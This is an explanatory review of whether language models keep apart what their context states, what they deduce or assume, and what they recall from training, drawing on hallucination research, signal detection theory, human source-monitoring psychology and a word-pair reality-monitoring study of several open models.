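# Do language models separate what they were told from what they infer? The evidence and how to measure it

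## What it means to be told, to infer and to assume

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. People use these models to summarise emails, answer questions about documents and act on the output of other software. In all of these uses, it matters whether a statement in the answer repeats the material the model received or is something the model worked out, guessed or learned in training. Psychologists use the term source monitoring for how people keep such things apart, and some trace many confident errors to people mistaking their own conclusions for something they saw or heard. Testing whether language models make the same mistake requires definitions first, because "the model made it up" covers several different faults.

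A model's answers draw on two sources. One is its *context*, all the text it can read while answering, including instructions, the conversation, documents and the output of any tool it ran. The other is its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, which hold what researchers call parametric knowledge. The two can conflict, and Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, points to studies in which models then ignore the context. More often, context helps. *KScope* (2025) reports that supporting context made consistently correct answers more common across nine models, though in some cases it led the models to guess.

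*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes how a model produces an answer. The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words), and each of several dozen layers computes an internal state for every token's position. Attention lets the state at one position draw on the states at earlier ones, and the answer comes from the last position after the final layer. Information from the document and information from the model's weights therefore end up in the same internal states, and the wording of the answer may not show which of the two a claim came from. The model also processes each sentence it writes as part of the context, along with the user's words, so a claim in the context may be the model's own guess from two sentences earlier rather than something it was told.

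### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a model receives this note: "The Prado closes at 20:00. Dana arrived at 21:00 and went home." It could then make four kinds of claims.

| Kind | Definition | Example | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told | The material given to the model, tool output included, states it | Dana arrived at 21:00 | The note is wrong |
| Deduced | It must be true if the told claims are true | She came an hour after closing time | The note is wrong |
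| Assumed | The told material suggests it without guaranteeing it | She left because the museum was shut | The note is wrong, or the guess is |
| Recalled | The model brings it from training | The Prado is in Madrid | The training data were wrong or are out of date |

Deduced and assumed claims are both *inferred*, but the distinction between them matters most. Dana may have gone home because she felt ill, or she may have come only to meet a friend at the entrance. The note gives no reason, and readers supply one so easily that they hardly notice they are guessing.

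The boundaries between these kinds of claim are less clear than they look in the table. Even the deduced claim depends on reading "arrived" as "arrived at the Prado". *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by treating knowledge of the language, including how people ordinarily use it, as part of the document. Some claims also mix the kinds. "Dana was in Madrid at nine in the evening" needs one premise from the note and one from training. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries and put 9% in a class for such claims, which the document supports only in combination with outside knowledge. Another 61% restated the document and 13% followed from it without restating it, and these two classes correspond closely to told and deduced claims. A further 12% had support neither in the document nor in outside knowledge.

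### Source, truth and confidence

The source of a claim does not determine whether it is true. If the note is out of date and the museum now closes at 22:00, "the Prado closes at 20:00" is still a told claim, but it is false, and the deduced claim loses its support. If Dana later confirms that she left because the doors were locked, the assumed claim was true, but it was still an assumption when the model wrote it.

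A model makes an *inference-as-fact error* when it presents a claim it assumed as one it was told, whether or not the claim is true. "According to the note, Dana left because the museum was shut" is such an error even if Dana confirms it. In a summary, the sentence is still an error without "according to the note", since readers expect a summary to report its source. An unlabelled guess is a problem even when it is true, because readers can't distinguish it from a false one. They may trust it as part of the note, whereas a label would show them that it needs checking.

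A model's stated confidence can be accurate even when the model misreports where its claims came from. A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so that of 100 claims it makes at 80% confidence, about 80 are true. If it had assumed all 100 claims but introduced each with "according to the note", it would still be calibrated, although every attribution would be wrong. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are right. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) similarly criticizes the standard calibration score for mixing a model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones with its general tendency toward confidence or caution.

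*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty helps identify unsupported statements. It compared 46 ways of scoring uncertainty on four tasks. In one task, human annotators had marked every passage that the supplied context did not support, whether or not it was true. The link between uncertainty and error varied widely across tasks and models, and was often weak. The three models were small and old (the largest was Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters), so the exact strengths may not carry over to current systems. Even if they don't, a model can be confident in a guess, particularly a good one such as the Prado guess.

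### Where the error falls among hallucinations

Made-up output usually goes by the name *hallucination*, and the literature divides it in two ways that do not line up.

One division is between output that is *unfaithful*, meaning the context does not support it, and output that is *non-factual*, meaning it is false of the world. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, describe the reverse case, in which a model whose training data ended in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. After the Paris Games that answer is false, but it agrees with everything the model had access to, and they do not call it a hallucination.

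Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the two standards into symbols. Write R for the reference text, c for a claim in the answer, and R ⊨ c for "R gives sufficient evidence for c". An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any c with R ⊭ c. It fails on factual correctness only if R contradicts some c, or if some c is a specific factual claim, such as a date or a name, and is false. A true claim that R neither supports nor contradicts therefore breaks the first rule but not the second. When Valjakka and colleagues switched automated judges' instructions from the first rule to the second, the judgments agreed more closely with human labels of factual correctness for most pairings of judge and answering model.

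The other division is between *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucination, whose definitions have changed over time. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, called a hallucination intrinsic when it garbles information from the document and extrinsic when it adds information that a reader could not directly infer from the document. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, defined intrinsic output as contradicting the source and extrinsic output as neither supported nor contradicted by it, so extrinsic output may be correct. Bang and colleagues later defined "extrinsic" in relation to the training data and used "intrinsic" for anything the input doesn't support.

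Dana's reason for leaving is therefore extrinsic by the 2022 definition and arguably intrinsic by the 2025 one. Under the 2020 definition it may not count as a hallucination at all, because Maynez and colleagues exempted whatever a reader can infer from the document and did not specify how firm the inference has to be. Whichever definition is used, an inference-as-fact error is unfaithful on a strict reading and can be true or false, so a test of factual correctness misses every such error that happens to be true.

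Working classifications disagree just as much. Ding and colleagues' definitions class an assumed claim as "fabricated", along with inventions that have no basis in the text. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) proposes more permissive rules for grading machine-written medical notes. It grades the note "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) as "supported" when a patient reports burning stomach pain and antacid use. That verdict is defensible for a reader with clinical training, but it would be much harder to defend without the word "likely". *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) counts whatever the context entails as contextual knowledge and everything else as parametric knowledge. By that rule, Dana's motive came from the model's training, although the training data presumably contained nothing about Dana.

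The closest existing label is *circumstantial inference*, from Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton (2024), *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*. In one of their dialogues, Greg and Betsy argue over who will pick up Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", though nobody in the dialogue does. Such inferences made up about 38% of the errors in summaries by GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, against 1% for BART, an older summariser. These are shares of errors, and the models are now several generations old, so the figures do not show how often current models make such inferences. They do suggest that as cruder mistakes become rarer, plausible guesses can make up more of the remaining errors.

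### Registering, naming, marking and acting

A model could handle the difference between told and assumed claims well in one respect and badly in another. The evidence tests four abilities one by one:

- *Registering*: the model's internal activity differs between told and assumed claims. Researchers look for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off that activity.
- *Naming*: asked whether the note gives Dana's reason for leaving, the model answers that it does not.
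- *Marking*: with no prompting about sources, the model writes "presumably because the museum was shut".
- *Acting*: asked to rebook the visit for an earlier hour, the model first checks with Dana why she left.

Laubrock's experiments show that a model can register a distinction internally without naming it correctly in its answers. He compared six openly available models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. When a statement contained a negation, probes could detect almost perfectly in every model whether it was true, but several of the raw models did not use this information in their answers. Post-training fixed those answers. On a second task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text, post-training made the answers worse on average, although probes still separated the texts well. Neither task concerns told and assumed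 claims, so for that distinction the results show only that such a gap is possible and that training can widen or close it.

Naming is sometimes very easy for a model. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models identified the words they had generated themselves with 100% accuracy in a single-trial test, because they could look those words up in the context. A model can also look up the two sentences of the Prado note while they remain in its context, which a person working from memory can't do.

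A model can label information correctly without acting on that label. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters that identified the more reliable of two sources in about 99–100% of cases. Swapping the sources' track records shifted the models' final choices by 0 to 4 percentage points. Other systems that recognised the better source about as well showed much larger shifts, so the disconnect is specific to particular models. A similar gap appears in *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), where models followed instructions from two speakers, one of whom was a less reliable guide to what she left unsaid. Some models' confidence ratings reflected this unreliability, but that did not reliably lead them to seek the missing information effectively.

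### Discrimination and leaning

Naming is the easiest of the four to score, and also easy to score badly. Suppose testers show a model 100 told claims and 100 assumed claims and ask of each whether the model was told it. The model answers "told" for 90 of the told claims and for 40 of the assumed ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for judgements of this kind, calls the first proportion the hit rate, H, and the second the false-alarm rate, F. It then computes

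d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Here z(0.90) ≈ 1.28 and z(0.40) ≈ −0.25, so d′ ≈ 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53. A d′ of zero means that the model cannot tell the two kinds apart.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain the formula in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Each item produces some amount of evidence, and the judge answers yes when the evidence exceeds a cut-off called the criterion. The evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, one for each kind of item, and d′ is the distance between their peaks. In their worked example, the peaks are two standard deviations apart, and a fairly lax criterion yields 93% hits and 31% false alarms. Lowering the criterion further raises both rates but does not change d′. A second number, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures the judge's bias toward one answer,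 and negative values mean a tendency to answer "told".

The table applies this to four imaginary models. When there are equal numbers of both kinds of claim, overall accuracy is 0.5 + (H − F)/2, according to a University of Birmingham teaching handout.

| Model | "Told" on told claims | "Told" on assumed claims | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 75% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
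| B | 98% | 70% | 64% | 1.53 | −1.29 |
| C | 78% | 22% | 78% | 1.54 | 0 |
| D | 99% | 99% | 50% | 0 | −2.33 |

Models A, B and C are equally good, to within rounding, at separating told claims from other claims, and differ only in how readily they answer "told". Model D answers "told" to nearly everything and cannot distinguish the two at all, but it scores higher than the other three when the test includes only told claims.

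Instructions readily shift leanings of this sort. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) measured how 13 models separate unsafe requests from safe ones under eight kinds of system prompt. The kind of prompt accounted for about 29% of the otherwise unexplained variance in the criterion and 8% of that in d′. All 13 models refused more readily when told to refuse unsafe requests than when told to answer directly. If source judgements behave the same way, telling a model to flag its assumptions could make it flag more of both told and assumed claims, without increasing d′.

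The measure is independent of leaning only if both bell curves are normal and equally wide, and we can't check this from yes-or-no answers. Cacioli tested three models on factual questions over 168,000 trials and found unequal widths in all three models. Graded answers, from "certainly told" to "certainly not told", avoid much of this problem. With them, we can plot hits against false alarms as the criterion moves, and the area under that curve measures discrimination without requiring equal widths.

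## What psychology found about people who mistake inferences for knowledge

The claim that many confident errors begin as unnoticed inferences comes from *Knowing with Certainty*, by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1977). In five experiments, they showed that people who feel sure of an answer are wrong far more often than they expect, but they had much weaker evidence for why this happens.

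### How often people are wrong when they feel certain

In the first experiment, participants answered general-knowledge questions in several formats and gave the probability that each answer was right. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that about 20% of the answers people called certain were wrong. In the second, participants judged which of two causes of death was more common and stated odds instead of a probability, since odds leave more room at the top of the scale. In the third, the researchers first taught participants what odds mean. The last two experiments tested how seriously participants took their odds by letting them bet money on their answers, which they were willing to do.

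Odds of 50:1 correspond to a probability of 50/51, so at most about 2% of answers given those odds or higher should be wrong. In the third experiment, 16.6% were. The error rate for these answers was 73.9% on 18 questions that the researchers called "deceptive" and 8.9% on the other 88.

Fischhoff and colleagues suggested that people often infer an answer from things they know and then treat that answer as knowledge too. For example, someone asked whether most of the world's cacao comes from Africa or South America may know that the cacao tree is native to South America and conclude that most cacao still comes from there, when most of it comes from Africa. Someone asked whether the potato is native to Ireland or Peru may think of Ireland's long dependence on potatoes and choose Ireland, when the answer is Peru. Both people start from a true fact, but the first assumes that a crop grows mainly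 where it originated, and the second assumes that it originated where people famously ate it. Both assumptions are plausible, but a person who never notices making one has no reason to question it. The cacao answer is an assumed claim based on a recalled one, and the person gives it the confidence that only the recalled claim deserves. Fischhoff and colleagues also describe someone who confidently misdated a conference, as an example of how a date can feel remembered when the person has inferred it.

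They offered all this as a framework for thinking about certainty, not as an explanation of their results, and it should be read that way. The three percentages from the third experiment give a rough estimate of how much the deceptive questions mattered. If w is the share of extremely confident answers that were given to deceptive questions, then 73.9w + 8.9(1 − w) = 16.6, so w is about 0.12. Deceptive questions therefore drew about 12% of these answers and a little over half of the errors among them. The other errors came from ordinary questions, on which people were still wrong more than four times as often as their odds implied.

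The deceptive questions were a sixth of the total and drew half the errors, but this is weaker support for the account than it seems. A question counted as deceptive because most people got it wrong, so it is hardly surprising that confident people got it wrong too. The label also doesn't show how anyone reached an answer. A person may choose Ireland without inferring anything, because they remember a teacher once telling them so. Another may correctly choose Peru through an inference as loose as one that leads others to Ireland, perhaps from having seen many kinds of potato in a photograph of a Peruvian market.

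### Implications that people remember as statements

There is much better evidence that people confuse what they inferred with what they heard. Harris and Monaco reviewed early work on this in *The Psychology of Pragmatic Implication* (1978). A pragmatic implication is a claim that a sentence leads the hearer to assume. Chaffin (1979) cites them for a closely related distinction between necessary inferences, which depend on knowledge of the language, and invited inferences, which depend on knowledge of the world.

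*Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences* gives a test for whether a sentence merely invites an inference. If the inference can be denied after a "but" and the sentence still makes sense, the inference was not guaranteed. "The karate champion hit the cinder block, but did not break it" makes sense, so the first half does not guarantee that the block broke. The paper uses sentences like this one because readers readily supply the missing outcome.

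People also mistook inferences for facts in longer material, the testimony in a mock trial. Some listeners heard a witness say "I rang the burglar alarm", while others heard "I ran up to the burglar alarm". They then rated statements about the testimony as true, false or of indeterminate truth value. Half the listeners did this immediately and half did it two days later. Those who heard only that the witness ran up to the alarm should have rated the claim that he or she rang it "indeterminate", but they generally remembered it as a definite fact. Half the listeners had been specifically warned before the testimony not to treat implications as facts, but the warning did not prevent the error.

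Recall tests gave similar results. "The safe-cracker put the match to the fuse" suggests that he lit the fuse, though he may have failed, for example because the match was damp. When people were given a cue and tried to recall sentences like this, they got 19% of the items right, while 26% of their responses were the implications.

Chan and McDermott (2006), in *Remembering pragmatic inferences*, examined whether people in these tests know that they are filling a gap and give the likeliest wording because the task demands an answer. Participants heard sentences such as one about a flimsy shelf that weakened under the weight of books, which people often remember as a shelf that broke. For each memory, they reported whether they remembered hearing the word, just knew that they had heard it, or were guessing. Their reports for false memories were indistinguishable from those for true ones, so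 introspection gave them no useful warning of their errors. This matters for testing source attribution because a sincere answer to "did you hear that or infer it?" can be wrong without the speaker having any way to notice.

People misremember sentences for many reasons, so a test like this needs a comparison. *Can we learn from errors?* used 32 Portuguese sentences. Each participant saw 16 that only implied an outcome and 16 that stated one. The researchers rotated the material across four sets, so that one group could read "The baby stayed awake all night" while another read "The baby cried all night". The crying is an assumed claim for the first group and a told claim for the second, so any difference in how the groups remember it can't be due to crying being especially memorable. The study also found that retrieving the sentences made it easier for people to correct their false memories.

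Context can also determine which inference people make. "Lisa began the book" doesn't specify whether she began reading it or writing it. In *Context Breeds False Memories for Indeterminate Sentences*, Riven and de Almeida (2021) found that people had no default reading of such sentences on their own. When a story around the sentence favoured one activity, people inferred that activity and also formed false memories of the sentence. Longer, richer documents may therefore make this error more likely, because they give readers more to infer from.

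The same confusion occurs without language. Brewer and Treyens (1981) had participants wait briefly in what looked like a graduate student's office, then gave them a surprise memory test in another room. Of the 30 who wrote down everything they could recall, 29 remembered the desk and the chair next to it. Nine remembered books, although the researchers had made sure the office had none. Only eight recalled a skull that was there. Other work has found similar errors about where things were. After seeing a kitchen scene with a pan on a stool, people were more likely to wrongly accept a picture of the pan on the stove than one of the pan on the floor.

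### How people judge where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out what is now the standard framework for how people judge where a memory came from. In this framework, memories carry no label giving their source, and people would make few of these mistakes if they did. People judge the source from the memory's qualities, usually quickly and without noticing. A memory with a lot of sight, sound and place in it seems like something that happened. One that includes traces of mental effort, such as searching for a word, seems like something the person thought up. People can also reason about the source more slowly ("I can't have seen that, I was in Lisbon").

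The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives everyday examples of confusion about where a memory came from, such as wondering whether you took your medication or only thought about taking it, and telling a joke to the person you heard it from. Psychologists use the narrower term *reality monitoring* for telling apart what came from outside and what came from one's own mind. In a common test, people read some word pairs and complete others themselves, and later say which were which. Researchers have since given a version of this test to language models. HED, a vocabulary for labelling experimental data, also lists tests where the source is not a person, in which participants must remember whether they saw or heard an item, or which mental task they performed on it.

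The framework explains why people so easily remember pragmatic implications as things they heard. Solving a hard puzzle leaves memories of the effort, but concluding that the block broke takes no effort and produces a concrete event that is easy to picture. That event resembles something they heard in the qualities people use to judge where a memory came from. This explanation accounts for the pattern without proving the mechanism, but it has some independent support. Johnson, Kounios and Reeder, in *Time-Course Studies of Reality Monitoring and Recognition*, found that the accuracy of people's source judgements grew with time, and faster for imagined items than for perceived ones. This fits the idea that the two kinds of memory contain different mixes of information, some of which becomes available sooner. Vivid imagery does not always cause confusion, however. In the study with the karate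 champion, imagining the actions reduced false memories.

These errors depend partly on who is speaking. In *Leading Questions and Memory Pragmatic Constraints*, Dodd and Bradshaw showed participants slides of an accident and then asked questions that presupposed a detail the slides had not shown. When the questions had no stated source, people later "remembered" the detail. When the questions supposedly came from the defendant's lawyer, the effect disappeared. In a second experiment, the details came in a transcript of an eyewitness account, and people again "remembered" them if the witness was a neutral bystander. So people can keep a claim out of memory when they have a reason to distrust its source, but they seldom have a comparable reason to distrust their own inferences.

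The other concerns access to the exact words. In *The Verbatim Access Effect*, participants were told during a task that the speaker wasn't suggesting they were responding too slowly, but that it was important to give the first response that came to mind. Most of us would take that as a complaint. Asked afterwards, participants were significantly less likely to agree that the speaker had *said* they were too slow if they could read or hear the wording again. Telling them to think carefully about exactly what the speaker had said made no difference. Together with the failed warning in the mock trial, this suggests that seeing the text again helps people more than being told to be careful. Language models can usually look the wording up, so they should make fewer errors from forgetting it, but they could still read an implication into it.

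### Why confidence runs ahead of accuracy

Besides misremembering an inference as something they were told, people can be too confident in it. Koriat and colleagues investigated whether overconfidence comes from how people use evidence. In their first experiment, 73 volunteers answered one set of ten two-choice questions normally. For a second set, they first wrote down reasons for and against each option. This brought their confidence much closer to their accuracy, and the remaining overconfidence was mostly in answers they rated at 90% or higher.

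That improvement could have come from effort alone. In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each. Only the contradicting reasons produced a significant improvement. The supporting reasons changed nothing, which Koriat and colleagues took as a sign that people already think of them when they judge their confidence. People evidently found it hard to write contradicting reasons, since 11 of the 66 participants asked for them wrote only or mostly supporting ones. The researchers excluded those 11, but the improvement was still significant with them included.

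The group that wrote both kinds of reasons should have become better calibrated too, but it didn't. Its contradicting reasons were often qualifications of the supporting ones, and 44 more people who wrote the reasons before choosing did no better. Thinking of one good reason for an answer may be enough to cause the bias. This fits the ratings from the first experiment, where confidence correlated at 0.56 with the total strength of the reasons people gave for their chosen answer and at 0.00 with the strength of the reasons against it.

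Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2017), in *Known Unknowns*, argued that people can weigh all the evidence they have fairly and still be overconfident, because they ignore the evidence they don't have. In their first study, which was correlational, 134 students answered ten two-choice questions, listed reasons for their confidence on three of them, and later rated each reason from 1 (completely known) to 7 (completely unknown). A reason rated near 7 would be a remark about missing information.

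On those three questions the students averaged 67.4% confidence and got 62.2% right, so they were overconfident by 5.2 percentage points. Each extra point on the unknown scale went with 3.1 points less confidence and 3.8 points less overconfidence. Two coders, who did not know the hypothesis, separately rated how far the reasons favoured the chosen answer. These ratings did not predict overconfidence, and on their own they explained 2% of the variation in confidence. Adding the unknown ratings raised this to 15%. Within individuals, too, overconfidence was lower on the questions where students had listed more unknowns. Walters and colleagues acknowledge that the causation could run the other way, with people who already feel unsure being more likely to mention what they don't know.

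Two experiments dealt with that problem by randomly assigning people to a prompt. People given "consider the unknowns" had to name two missing pieces of information that would help settle the question. Those given "consider the alternative", adapted from Koriat and colleagues, had to give reasons in favour of an option they had rejected. Study 2 compared three separate groups, 254 people in all, on eight four-choice questions. In Study 3, 250 people answered ten two-choice questions without a prompt and then ten more with one of the two prompts.

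| Study and condition | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 |
| Study 2, alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 |
| Study 2, unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 |
| Study 3, alternative group, before | 68.0% | 63.5% | 4.5 |
| Study 3, alternative group, after | 66.0% | 62.6% | 3.4 |
| Study 3, unknowns group, before | 67.8% | 62.3% | 5.5 |
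| Study 3, unknowns group, after | 62.8% | 62.0% | 0.8 |

Considering the unknowns significantly reduced overconfidence in both studies. Considering the alternative reduced it only marginally in Study 2 (p = 0.07) and not significantly in Study 3. The abstract of *Known Unknowns* says the first prompt works better, and the evidence is fairly good that it lowers confidence more. The evidence that it reduces overconfidence more is weaker. The direct comparison of the two prompts on overconfidence was not significant in either study (p = 0.16 in Study 3), and a significant result for one prompt but not the other does not show that the two differ.

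The prompts also seem to work in different ways. In Study 2, the alternative prompt did not change confidence but raised the share of correct answers, presumably because some people noticed that the option they had rejected was better. This gain did not recur in Study 3, though Walters and colleagues quote a similar one from the 1980 work, from 62.9% correct to 69.7%. The unknowns prompt had no significant effect on accuracy in either study, and it isn't meant to, since learning that you lack a fact doesn't tell you what the fact is.

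In Study 3, Walters and colleagues tested whether the unknowns prompt reduced overconfidence specifically or made people less sure of everything, which would be less useful because it would also lower confidence that was already accurate. They compared topics on which people were normally overconfident, such as the calories in food, with topics on which they were not, such as the populations of US states. The prompt cut overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points on the first kind and had no significant effect on the second. The difference between those two effects fell just short of significance (p = 0.063), so the evidence that the prompt works selectively is promising but not conclusive.

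The prompt is also limited to unknowns that people can recall. An analyst estimating whether a country has nuclear weapons may know that enriched uranium is necessary but forget to ask whether the country has any. Walters and colleagues call this a *retrievable* unknown because a reminder can bring it to mind, but a reminder won't help someone who has never heard of enrichment.

The assumption behind the cacao answer is arguably a retrievable unknown. Asked what information is missing, a person might well write "I don't know where cacao grows today", which would reveal the mistake. Here *Known Unknowns* comes closest to the 1977 account, but it doesn't test that account, because many unknowns don't involve a hidden inference. For a question about engine sizes, one example shown to participants was not knowing what a Mazda CX-5 is. A person with that gap has failed to consider something relevant,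 but hasn't mistaken a conclusion for a fact.

### Whether confident errors gather in inferences

Solid experiments therefore support two parts of the original account, that people remember inferences as things they saw or heard and that neglecting what they don't know contributes to overconfidence. The 1977 suggestion also requires that confident errors be especially common among answers people inferred without noticing, which none of these experiments measured. A test has to compare the error rates of inferred and remembered answers, because if most answers involve some inference, most errors will too, even if inferring is no riskier than remembering.

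Koriat and colleagues told participants that a reason could be a fact they knew, something they vaguely remembered, an assumption or a gut feeling, and encouraged them to show how sure they were of it. Sorting the answers by type of reason might have given a first indication of whether confident errors clustered among the assumptions, but they decided against analysing the content because the questions covered such varied subjects. In their second experiment, they also encouraged participants to indicate the source of their evidence. The group that gave only supporting reasons received this instruction too, and its calibration did not improve. Asking people where a reason came from apparently does not reduce overconfidence, at least when they look only for reasons that support their answer.

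The memory experiments can't show whether people's confident errors are concentrated in their inferences, because of how researchers design them. Steyvers and Hemmer (2012) point out that a typical false-memory study withholds the item people would most expect, as Brewer and Treyens did with the books. In an office without books, everyone who infers books is wrong. Most real offices have some, so the same inference would usually be right there and would help a person whose memory of the room was patchy. The deceptive questions of 1977 were similarly selected, since the popular answer to each is false. Such material can show that a confusion exists, but the error rate it produces depends on how often the researcher has arranged for the natural guess to fail. To find out where confident errors are concentrated, researchers would have to choose questions without regard to whether the obvious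 inference is true, and record how people reached each answer before marking it.

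## Whether models can tell their own words from the user's

Authorship is the easiest kind of source to test in a language model, because researchers have the whole transcript and can check every judgement about where a word came from against it, whereas psychologists have to work out after the fact how a person reached an answer. Errors about authorship also matter in practice, since a model that mistakes its own earlier guess for something the user said will then treat an assumed claim as a told one. But authorship is only a stand-in for the difference between told and inferred claims. A model that summarises the Prado note writes both the told claims and the assumed ones.

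### A word-pair test

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Saurabh Ranjan, Konstantina Sokratous and Brian Odegaard gave models the word-pair task that psychologists use to test reality monitoring in people. In half the trials, the model receives two words and has to copy the second. In the other half, the second word is left blank, and the model has to fill in an English word it has not used before. It also rates how close the two words are in meaning. It then judges whether the second word was "external" (provided in the task) or "internal" (its own), and rates its confidence from 1 to 6.

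The researchers arranged these steps in three ways. In the single-turn arrangement, the model does everything in one reply, and each pair starts a new conversation. The trial chain spreads the same steps over four turns, so the model has already written the second word in an earlier message when the researchers ask about its source. In the delayed test, the model works through a block of 10 or 20 pairs before answering questions about them. Each question shows only the first word of a pair.

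They tested six models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3 (two with 12 billion parameters and two with 27 billion), Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 4, which divides its parameters among 16 expert networks and uses only some of them for each token. All six are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so current systems may not fail in the same ways.

Every model scored 100% on its own words in both the single-turn and trial-chain tests, where the blank and the word that filled it were still in view. Scores on supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 got 94% of them right in a single turn and 100% in the trial chain, while the ordinary version of Gemma 3 12B got 48% right in the trial chain.

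Many of these errors began when the model failed to copy the supplied word, before it was asked about sources. Gemma 3 12B failed to copy the word on 63% of single-turn trials. If a model writes a word of its own instead, "internal" correctly describes that word's source, but the scoring counts the answer as wrong. Ranjan and colleagues call these copying errors "reading hallucinations" and found that they were the strongest predictor of a wrong source judgement. When a model had copied the word correctly, its predicted accuracy on the source question was 91% for Gemma 3 12B and at least 95% for the four other models with a reliable estimate.

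Copying errors don't explain everything, however. Gemma 3 12B miscopied only 10% of the supplied words in the trial chain. It had correctly identified the source of all 53 words that it copied correctly in a single turn, but in the trial chain, two turns after copying, it did so for only 54% of the 129 words that it had copied correctly and wrongly labelled the rest as its own.

### What a delay and feedback changed

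In the delayed test, models did worse on their own words than on supplied ones, reversing the earlier pattern. In half of the runs, they also received feedback after each answer. The table gives average accuracy across the six models and both list lengths. The last column is the unweighted average of the other two, since each run had equal numbers of both kinds of word.

| Delayed test | Supplied words | Model's own words | Both |
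|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Guessing would score 50% overall. Without feedback, the models scored little better than that and were heavily biased toward answering "external". One of the Gemma 3 27B versions called every one of its own words external in 376 of 400 runs. Most models had a d′ (a measure of how well they distinguished their own words from supplied ones) near zero, so their 76% accuracy on supplied words came largely from answering "external" to nearly everything. With feedback, the bias shrank, but overall accuracy did not improve.

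Llama 3.3 was the exception. Without feedback, its d′ averaged 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. These scores are better than they look, because the standard correction for perfect scores limits d′ even for a model that makes no mistakes. On the shorter test, which had only five words of each kind, the limit is about 2.8. Llama 4, which has the most total parameters of the six, did about as well as the small models. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that performance depends on the size of the individual expert networks, but one model of this type is weak evidence for that.

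Copying errors had less effect on source attribution after a delay. Without feedback, models attributed 79% of the correctly copied words to the right source and 68% of the miscopied ones. With feedback, they did slightly better on the miscopied words. Feedback also made copying errors more common.

On the shorter lists, feedback raised Llama 3.3's d′ to 2.28, but its confidence became misleading. Confidence was scored as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence carries no information. Llama 3.3 scored 0.34, which means its wrong answers tended to have higher ratings than its right ones. This score covers only runs in which the model made at least one mistake, because the measure requires both right and wrong answers. Among supplied words alone, Llama 3.3's confidence tracked its accuracy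 better with feedback than without. The combined score fell because the model rated its confidence differently for supplied words and its own words, in a way that did not match its accuracy on them.

Across all six models, confidence ratings after a delay barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On a six-point scale, ratings were 0.06 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with feedback. The identity of the model predicted the rating far better than the correctness of the answer did.

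With feedback, Gemma 3 12B's d′ on the shorter lists fell to −0.95, which means it answered "internal" more often for supplied words than for its own. The order of the items could explain a small part of this. In a shuffled list with five words of each kind, the word after a supplied one is also supplied only four times in nine, so a model that repeated the last correct answer would score slightly below chance. This effect is too weak to produce −0.95, and the experiment doesn't show what else contributed.

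The feedback also changed the task. While models were still working through the pairs, they received messages such as "Last trial was a perceived trial type", which recorded in the transcript where the word came from. Llama 3.3 may have improved just by reading these messages. It is more surprising that average accuracy stayed the same when the answers were in the context.

### Why a model fails with the transcript in view

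A chat transcript labels each message with a role, such as user or assistant, so a model can easily look up who wrote a message. In the delayed test, the label alone doesn't show who supplied a word. Suppose the user gives "mountain" and "snow", and the model copies "snow". The user then gives "ocean" and a blank, and the model writes "wave". Both "snow" and "wave" are now in messages labelled as the model's. To answer correctly, the model has to find the user's message with the first word of the pair, "mountain" or "ocean", and check whether a blank followed it.

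The models also had to reply with only the judgement and a confidence rating, so they could not write out the old pair before answering. Doing so would in effect have turned the delayed test back into an immediate one. Current systems that reason at length before replying would probably do much better on the test.

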